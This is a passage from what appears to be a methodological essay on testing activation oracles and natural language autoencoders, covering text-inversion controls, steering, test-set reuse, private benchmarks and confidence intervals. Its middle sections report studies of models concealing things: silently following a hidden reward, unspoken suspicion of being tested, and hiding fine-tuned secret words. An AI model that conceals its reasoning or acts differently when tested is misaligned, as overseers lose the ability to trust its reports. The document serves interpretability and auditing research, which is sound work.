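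If all the items share one question, such as "Is this statement true?", a swap only turns one test item into another and adds no information. Checking that the answers vary with the activations is then enough. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a clear failure of this kind. The researchers gave Qwen arithmetic problems to answer without written reasoning, and asked the oracle which number the model was about to produce. For problems whose answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138, the oracle answered "the number 10" every time. They caution that the right number may have been high on the oracle's list of likely answers. The target model may also not have worked out the answer by the middle layer that supplied the activations.

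Bauer and colleagues used a swap test in training. One of their five criteria for rewarding an oracle's answers was that the answer should change when the activations come from a meaningfully different context. They don't report this criterion's effect separately, and the reward as a whole improved some scores and lowered others. The criterion is too weak to use as a test, because an oracle that invents a new answer each time would pass. A test should also check that the new answer is right.

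A swap test doesn't detect text inversion. An oracle that recovers the city's name from the swapped activations will pass, as it should if the claim is only that the oracle uses the activations.

### Same words, different state

To find out whether a reader extracts more than the words in front of it, a researcher can keep those words fixed and change the target model's state. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a careful attempt. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. For example, one version gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gives only its floor area. In the model's reasoning they found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", which don't reveal whether anything is missing. They then asked the oracle about the activations under three conditions:

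| Problem | Words at the chosen position | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

In the first two rows, the oracle reported missing information 19 points more often when something really was missing, but this rise to 78% probably came from differences in wording. When the words were identical, the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases, and judging by the percentages, the one change was in the wrong direction. According to the body of the post, the oracle also never identified what was missing, though its summary lists one success in 54.

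This is good evidence that the oracle's answers depended on the words. It is weaker evidence that the oracle overlooked something, because the model may not represent the missing fact while it processes a neutral phrase. Training a probe on only the activations at the copied phrases, using some of the problem pairs, and testing it on the rest could show whether the model does represent the fact there.

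In a second experiment, the researchers took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the model was about to reconsider, and edited the reasoning before the chosen words so that the model would reconsider for a different reason. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity and the edited version checked the last digit, but both ended with ". Wait,". The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the digits other than the last.

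Out of 15 edited cases, the oracle updated its answer correctly in 8, didn't update in 5, and changed to a wrong answer in 2. All 8 correct updates restated a word that appeared just before the chosen tokens. The oracle must have extracted that word from the activations, since the chosen tokens hadn't changed, but an auditor could have found it by reading the previous sentence.

AObench's activation-sensitivity task also pairs identical tokens with different earlier text. Bauer and colleagues call it a relatively clean test and report that their new recipe improved the score substantially. The edited-reasoning results suggest some caution, because an oracle can pass by recovering the earlier text. Keeping the chosen tokens fixed rules out one kind of text inversion, but the whole input must stay fixed to rule out the rest.

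### Changing the state directly

Steering does this by adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* steered a model with a vector for the concept of pirates, at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.15, the model's reply to a question about its day was almost the same as without steering, and a language model given the reply flagged nothing unusual. The oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". At 0.5, the model itself talked like a pirate.

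This is the best evidence in that study that an oracle can extract information that isn't in the text, but it involves only one concept, and steering may be an unusually easy case. A constant vector pushes every activation in the same direction, much as narrow fine-tuning can, so the result may not apply to a belief the model forms on its own partway through a problem.

### Natural language autoencoders

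A newer kind of reader needs neither questions nor labels. In a natural language autoencoder, one language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short passage of text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns that passage back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two together to minimise

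$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The autoencoders in their paper account for 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

The verbalizer isn't given a question, so it can't pick up cues from one. Text inversion is still possible, since repeating the input would be a good way to help the reconstructor rebuild the activation. The verbalizer also starts out by learning to summarize the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it sometimes quotes the input word for word. It can't quote everything, because they limit each explanation to under 500 tokens and train on longer inputs. They also concede that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all the tasks they used to measure progress during training, so those scores don't show that the autoencoder extracts more than the text.

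Several of their other experiments are better controlled. One tests whether the two models use a private code, which would let them reconstruct activations well even if the text's readable meaning were irrelevant. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

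In another experiment, researchers edited the explanation and tested whether the target model's behaviour changed. Claude Opus 4.6 received a system prompt with a formula that rewards even numbers and was then asked for an odd number. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the verbalizer's explanations, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the better choice, so it can't have worked just by making the words in the explanation more likely. This is evidence that the model uses what the explanation describes, which is a stronger claim than saying the activation encodes it.

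Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly use the verbalizer to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The verbalizer's explanations mentioned this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's own output never mentioned it. They checked this measure in three ways. It was higher on evaluations than on real use, it fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

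The first two checks change the text, so a verbalizer that only described how test-like the prompt was would pass both. The steering check is more informative because it keeps the evaluation prompts the same. In the main steering experiment, the measure moved as expected on all six evaluations, including two knowledge tests on which the model never mentioned being tested. The model's replies could still differ a little after steering, so differences in the text could explain some of the change.

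Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran the strictest control of this kind by holding the entire input constant. They fine-tuned three versions of each of four open models, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow", to hint at the word while concealing it. They gave these models' activations to verbalizers that had trained only on the original models. Four of the prompts asked for the secret word without containing any of the three words, and their text was identical for all three versions of a model.

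On that shared text, explanations included the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. The text and the verbalizer were the same for all three versions, so neither recovering the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the difference.

The explanations were partly wrong. One prompt contained only a request to state the secret word in a single word. For the moon version of Gemma 3 12B, the verbalizer described this prompt as a quiz listing facts about the moon, and for the ship version as a list of word associations for "ship". It seems to have treated the effect of fine-tuning as part of the input. An auditor who compared the explanation with the prompt would find a false statement and might discard the secret word along with it. This experiment also uses narrowly fine-tuned models, which may be easier to read than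 most.

The same comparison would help interpret one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, and the autoencoder's explanations sometimes named the study. But the autoencoder began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the study. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, which hadn't learned about the study, would show how often it names the study anyway.

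### What text inversion can still establish

Text inversion is a way of extracting information from activations. If a reader correctly recovers a word that the question doesn't reveal, that is evidence that the activations encode it. Bauer and colleagues make a similar argument in their footnote. Even if a text-only model matched the oracle on every task, they would still consider oracles useful for checking whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, and for auditing different models. They accept that oracles would then be no more useful than the text for monitoring what a model does.

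The argument supports claims about where information is. If a reader gets one activation from the end of a long document and names a person who appeared only in the first sentence, the model still has the name at that point, which nobody could learn from the document. The claim is much less interesting when the reader gets every activation, since Li and colleagues' inverter could reproduce the text almost perfectly from them. The claim also needs a no-activation baseline to show that the reader wasn't guessing.

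A reader may recover the prompt from the activations and infer from it what the model concluded. If the prompt looks like a test, for example, the reader could report that the model suspects a test even when it doesn't. Evidence that the reader detects the model's own conclusion has to come from cases where the text stays the same and the model's state differs, as in the steering and secret-word experiments.

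The distinction matters less for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be particularly valuable for these models, because a monitor that reads the text has no intermediate steps to work from. A reader could still recover the prompt and solve the problem itself, so researchers would need test cases where the target model makes a mistake that the reader would not make on its own.

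## Keeping the test set unused and reporting the result

A test set can lose its value even if no test item enters the training data. Researchers usually train many versions of a reader, and some use test scores to choose the layer, the wording of the question, the mixture of training tasks or the checkpoint (a copy of the reader saved partway through training). This partly fits the reader to the test items, so its score on them will tend to be too high.

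### The best of 20 equal checkpoints

Suppose a researcher saves 20 checkpoints of an oracle, and each of them would answer exactly half of all possible questions correctly. She scores them on the same 100 items. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so her best checkpoint will score about 59%. On 100 new items, the same checkpoint would average 50%.

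The excess depends on the number of versions she compares and, more strongly, on the number of items. These are the average excesses in percentage points, for equally good versions with independent errors and an accuracy of 50%:

| Versions compared | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

Real checkpoints from one training run make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the excess. If the scores of any two checkpoints correlate at $r$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With 20 checkpoints and 100 items, the excess is 6.6 points when $r$ is 0.5 and 3.0 points when $r$ is 0.9.

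Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is still sensible, because real checkpoints differ in quality. The mistake is to publish the score used to choose it. A confidence interval doesn't correct this, because it is centred on a number that is too high. For 59 right out of 100, the usual 95% interval runs from 49% to 68%, which barely contains the true accuracy of 50%.

### Choices that depend on earlier scores

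The table assumes that the researcher had all her versions ready before she scored any of them. In practice, she looks at the first scores and then decides what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues call this adaptive analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), and give tuning, feature selection and deciding when to stop training as everyday examples.

Adaptive choices, which depend on earlier test scores, can inflate a test score much more than picking the best of several readers does. Suppose 101 readers answer yes/no questions by flipping a coin, and each is scored on 100 items. If we reverse the answers of every reader that scored below 50%, the readers average 54% on those items. If we then combine all 101 by majority vote, the combined reader will get about 79% of the same items right, compared with about 63% for the best single reader, but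 it will still get only 50% of new items right. A researcher who keeps each change that raised the test score and drops each change that lowered it is doing something similar.

Dwork and colleagues propose letting researchers use the test set only through a program, Thresholdout, that limits what they learn from it. Thresholdout compares a reader's training score with its test score. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that they are close. Otherwise she gets the test score with random noise added. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the number of times it detects overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size.

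Their other program, SparseValidate, answers yes/no questions such as "Is this reader's accuracy at least 60%?" The argument for it is short. Let $\beta$ be the probability that a reader chosen in advance gets a misleading score, and let $K$ be the number of different ways the answers so far could have come out. Each set of answers leads the researcher to one next reader, so there are at most $K$ readers she could be about to test, and

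$$P(\text{misleading score}) \le K\beta$$

A score is misleading here if it is more than 10 points too high. With 1,000 independent items, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, limits $\beta$ to at most $e^{-20}$, or about 2 in a billion. Ten yes/no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, so the risk after ten answers is still below 3 in a million. If the researcher receives exact scores instead, each has 1,001 possible values, so after three scores the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

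The guarantee holds for more questions if most answers are the expected ones. Suppose the researcher may ask up to 100 yes/no questions but must stop after three unexpected answers. There are then 166,751 possible histories, and the bound is about 1 in 2,900. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also restricts the researcher to yes/no answers. Under its proposal, scientists form their hypotheses on a separate exploration set and use the held-out data only to confirm them before publication.

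These methods are hard to apply to readers. Thresholdout assumes that the training and held-out data come from the same source, so on a held-out dataset or task it would signal overfitting almost every time. SparseValidate avoids that problem, but its bound is too loose to be useful on small tests. With 100 items, $\beta$ can be as high as 0.135, and the bound exceeds 1 after three yes/no answers. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual risk is usually lower.

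### How much reuse has mattered in practice

Reusing test sets seems to have done little harm in the best-known image and competition benchmarks. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where entrants saw their scores on one held-out set throughout and the organisers used another only for the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first set.

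Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. But models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one, and the differences between models were larger there. If the gains had come from years of tuning to the old images, the newer models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

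The same may not hold for readers, because their tests are often tiny. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so the best of 20 equally accurate models would score only about 0.4 points above its true accuracy, even if the models' errors were independent. The reasoning-termination test of Ivanova and colleagues has 58 examples, and the Taboo test has 20 secret words. On 58 examples, the best of 20 equally accurate versions of a reader could score 12 points above its true accuracy.

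### Building the test and the training data together

Developers of oracles have a particular reason to reuse their tests. Bauer and colleagues advise others to build an evaluation that a good oracle should pass but that should be hard for a monitor that only reads text, and then to look for training tasks that raise the score. They worked this way themselves. For example, they compared layers on AObench and found that layer 22 scored 0.025 higher than layer 18. Using five neighbouring layers together raised the score by 0.05, and replacing web text with text written by the target model raised it by about 0.03. They report no score on a second set of tests that played no part in these choices.

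There is a good argument for their advice. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle's training loss can keep falling without any improvement in what the oracle can do, particularly in context prediction, so developers need some benchmark to check whether a change helped. Lucky choices are also unlikely to explain the total gain on AObench, because it is large and spread widely over the tasks, though luck is harder to rule out for the smaller steps.

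The error bars don't show whether the gain would hold on other test items. Bauer and colleagues typically trained three oracles per recipe, each from a different random seed, and their 95% intervals describe how much the average would vary with other seeds. All the oracles answered the same test items. If those items happen to suit layer 22, all three oracles will benefit, and the interval will be narrow even though the gain might not appear on other items.

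Bauer and colleagues hope for more evaluations that resist text inversion, and point out that researchers could also train on any they can produce in bulk. This training would probably improve oracles, but any table comparing them would have to mark which ones were trained on the benchmark.

The obvious solution is to keep two sets of tests. A team could develop its recipe on seven of AObench's 11 tasks and run the other four only once at the end. Ideally, another team would write the final tasks, because oracles may show the same shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found in language models.

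### Keeping a second set and generating new items

Using a second set makes the final score less precise. A researcher with 200 items could use 100 to choose among versions of her oracle and 100 for the final score, which raises the standard error of that score from 3.5 points to 5. But if she used all 200 both to choose the best of 20 equally good versions and to score it, luck would inflate the score by up to 6.6 points. Splitting the items removes that bias, but she can use the last 100 for a final score only once. If she dislikes the result, changes the oracle and runs them again, they have become validation data.

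If a program generates the test items, evaluators can always make new ones. AIcrowd's forum post *Phase 1 final evaluation question* describes this approach in a contest whose test items are small neural networks with random weights. The organisers score each entry on 50 public networks and 50 private ones, and watch for entries that do better on the public ones. After the first phase, each team picks up to two entries, which the organisers run on a newly generated set.

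Arithmetic problems and fictional people are as easy to generate as random networks. Hidden facts take more work, because each new fact requires fine-tuning another model organism. New items from an old generator contain the same shortcuts as the old items, so they protect only against tuning to particular items.

### A private test set in interpretability

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of a private test set in this field. It compares two kinds of method. One kind finds the circuit, the parts of a model and the connections between them that produce a behaviour. The other kind looks for a specific variable in the activations, such as the carried 1 in an addition, by converting the activations into a form where a researcher can change that variable alone. Methods of the second kind are often trained on activations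 and can overfit as probes and activation oracles can.

Each of the main tasks has a training set, a validation set and two test sets. Anyone can download the public test set and try out ideas on it. For the private one, researchers upload their circuit or their trained converter, and the organisers run it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which reports on a competition using the benchmark, list the sizes:

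| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Science questions, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Science questions, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

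In the indirect-object task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The private sentences use names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. Keeping the sentences private stops people from tuning to them, and using new names tests whether a method works beyond the names it was developed on.

A private test set becomes less reliable if people can query it without limit, because they can use exact scores to work out the answers. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) shows that the scores returned by one competition's first stage were enough to reach a perfect result and fourth place out of 848. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) therefore limited teams to two valid submissions a week. It ran from 14 May to 1 August, so a team that started at once could have received about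 22 scores. That is fairly safe with 1,000 items, but on the 50 colour questions, if the score were plain accuracy near 50%, the best of 22 equally good entries could score 13 points too high by chance.

The test set was used little during the event. According to Arad and colleagues, three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the other track. But the leaderboard has stayed open, and two submissions a week add up to 104 in a year.

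Even when a test set is private, researchers can fit their methods to the task. They had studied indirect object identification intensively for years before the benchmark appeared, and had kept the methods that worked on that task. Mueller and colleagues warn about this kind of narrow progress, and chose the colour and science questions partly because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them.

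A similar scheme for readers would have to hide the fine-tuned target models as well as the questions, because anyone with those models could compute the test activations and tune an oracle on them. The organisers would have to keep the texts, models and answers private, and run each submitted oracle themselves.

### What privacy costs

Only the organisers of a private test can check it for faults. Many of the faults that earlier sections describe were found because somebody could examine the data. These include a word counter that matched a probe, duplicate activations on both sides of a split, and a hint that gave away the label. The organisers also have to compare the private items with everyone's training data, since no entrant can.

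An outside researcher can't rerun the scoring with a new control without the test items. For example, someone who suspects that an oracle is reconstructing the input text needs the items to run the text-only comparison. If the organisers lose interest or funding, nobody can reproduce the published scores or add a new method to the table.

Organisers can reduce these drawbacks. They can release a public set made by the same process and report each method's scores on both sets. They can also release the code that generates the items but withhold the random seed. Publishing a SHA-256 hash of the private file lets anyone confirm later that the file hasn't changed, without revealing anything useful about its contents. The best option is to replace the private set on a fixed schedule and release the old one with every entrant's answers.

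For a single paper, releasing everything is usually the better choice. A private test set is worth the extra work when many groups will compete on a benchmark for years. A lone author can get much of the benefit by sealing the test data until the protocol is final, as *Before the Choice* did, and publishing it afterwards.

### Intervals for small tests

An unused test set can still be too small. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the oracle's 66% on multiple-choice questions about Qwen's reasoning was 10 correct answers out of 15. For a score $\hat p$ on $n$ independent items, the Wilson interval is

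$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. Ten out of 15 gives an interval of 42% to 85%. The simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down at the extremes. For 15 out of 15 its interval has no width at all, whereas Wilson's runs from 80% to 100%.

The baseline language model got 7 of the 15 right, an interval of 25% to 70%. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two readers are equally good, and when both answered the same questions, it is better to compare them question by question. In the most favourable case for the oracle, it got right every question the baseline did, plus three more. If two equally good readers differed on only three questions, one of them would be right on all three a quarter of the time. Even that case would therefore be weak evidence that the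 oracle is better.

### Counting sources instead of tokens

Large tests can be small in disguise. If a test has $n$ items, with $m$ from each source, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a reader's results on two items from the same source, then the test is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent items. Take a probe scored on 6,000 tokens, 60 from each of 100 documents, with $\rho = 0.5$. The effective sample size is 6,000 / (1 + 59 × 0.5), or about 197. If the accuracy is near 50%, a 95% interval based on 6,000 tokens is about 1.3 points either side of the score. The interval based on 197 is 7 points either side.

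Adding tokens from the same documents would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 100 / 0.5 = 200. Adding another 100 documents would double it. In the earlier invented example, an oracle scored 0.61 on 600 rows about five companies. If $\rho$ were 0.3, those rows would be equivalent to about 16 independent items, and the standard error would be 12 percentage points.

Researchers rarely know $\rho$, but they can avoid estimating it by using a bootstrap. With 100 documents, they draw 100 at random with replacement, keep all the tokens from each document drawn, and calculate the score. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The bootstrap works for AUC as well as accuracy, and for the difference between two readers if both are scored on the same draws. It is unreliable with only five companies or seven phrases, and a table with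 a separate result for each company or phrase is then more informative.

Random seeds also add uncertainty. With three training runs, a 95% interval for the average over seeds extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, instead of the usual 1.96, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. A paper that claims a recipe is better should report both this interval and the one for test items, since they measure different sources of uncertainty.

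A complete result fits in a few sentences. In this invented example, the last comparison matters most:

> The test covers 40 companies that appear in no training or validation text. We used 20 other companies to choose layer 18 and the question wording from 12 combinations, and scored the test set once. The oracle's accuracy was 0.61 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.69, resampling companies). An untrained copy scored 0.52, and a model given only the text scored 0.60.

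### A checklist for authors

1. **Training sources.** List every dataset the reader trained on, including unlabelled text and whatever went into its starting weights. Name the exact version of the target model that supplied the activations.
2. **Held-out unit.** Say whether the test holds out the wording, the fact, the dataset, the task or the target model, and how many separate units it contains.
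3. **Duplicate filter.** Say what the filter compared (questions, source texts or answers), which threshold it used and how many rows it removed.
4. **Selection data.** For each choice of layer, checkpoint, prompt, threshold and training mixture, name the data that decided it and the number of options tried. Say how many times anyone scored a version on the final test.
5. **Baselines.** Score them on the same items with the same number of attempts. A probe needs a classifier that uses only the text. An oracle needs an untrained copy, a run without activations and a model that gets the text.
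6. **Intervals.** Resample whole sources, and report variation between training runs separately.
7. **Release.** Publish the split, the questions, the reader's answer to every item and the scoring code. If some items stay private, say who can run the test and when the items will become public.

### A checklist for reviewers

| Item | What to check | If the paper leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Training sources | Whether the reader, or the model it started from, met the test facts in ordinary text | The answers may come from the reader's weights |
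| Held-out unit | Whether the claim is broader than the unit | Accept the claim only for the narrowest unit the split guarantees |
| Duplicate filter | Whether it could catch a reworded or translated item | Ask for a search of the source texts and a hand check of the closest pairs |
| Selection data | Whether a test score decided any setting | Treat the result as a validation score and ask for one run on new items |
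| Baselines | Whether they had comparable training data, attempts and text | Don't credit the activations with the score |
| Intervals | Whether $n$ counts tokens and rewordings or independent sources | Recalculate with the number of sources, which takes a minute |
| Release | Whether an outsider could rescore the reader with a new control | Ask for the answers to each item, even if the items must stay private |
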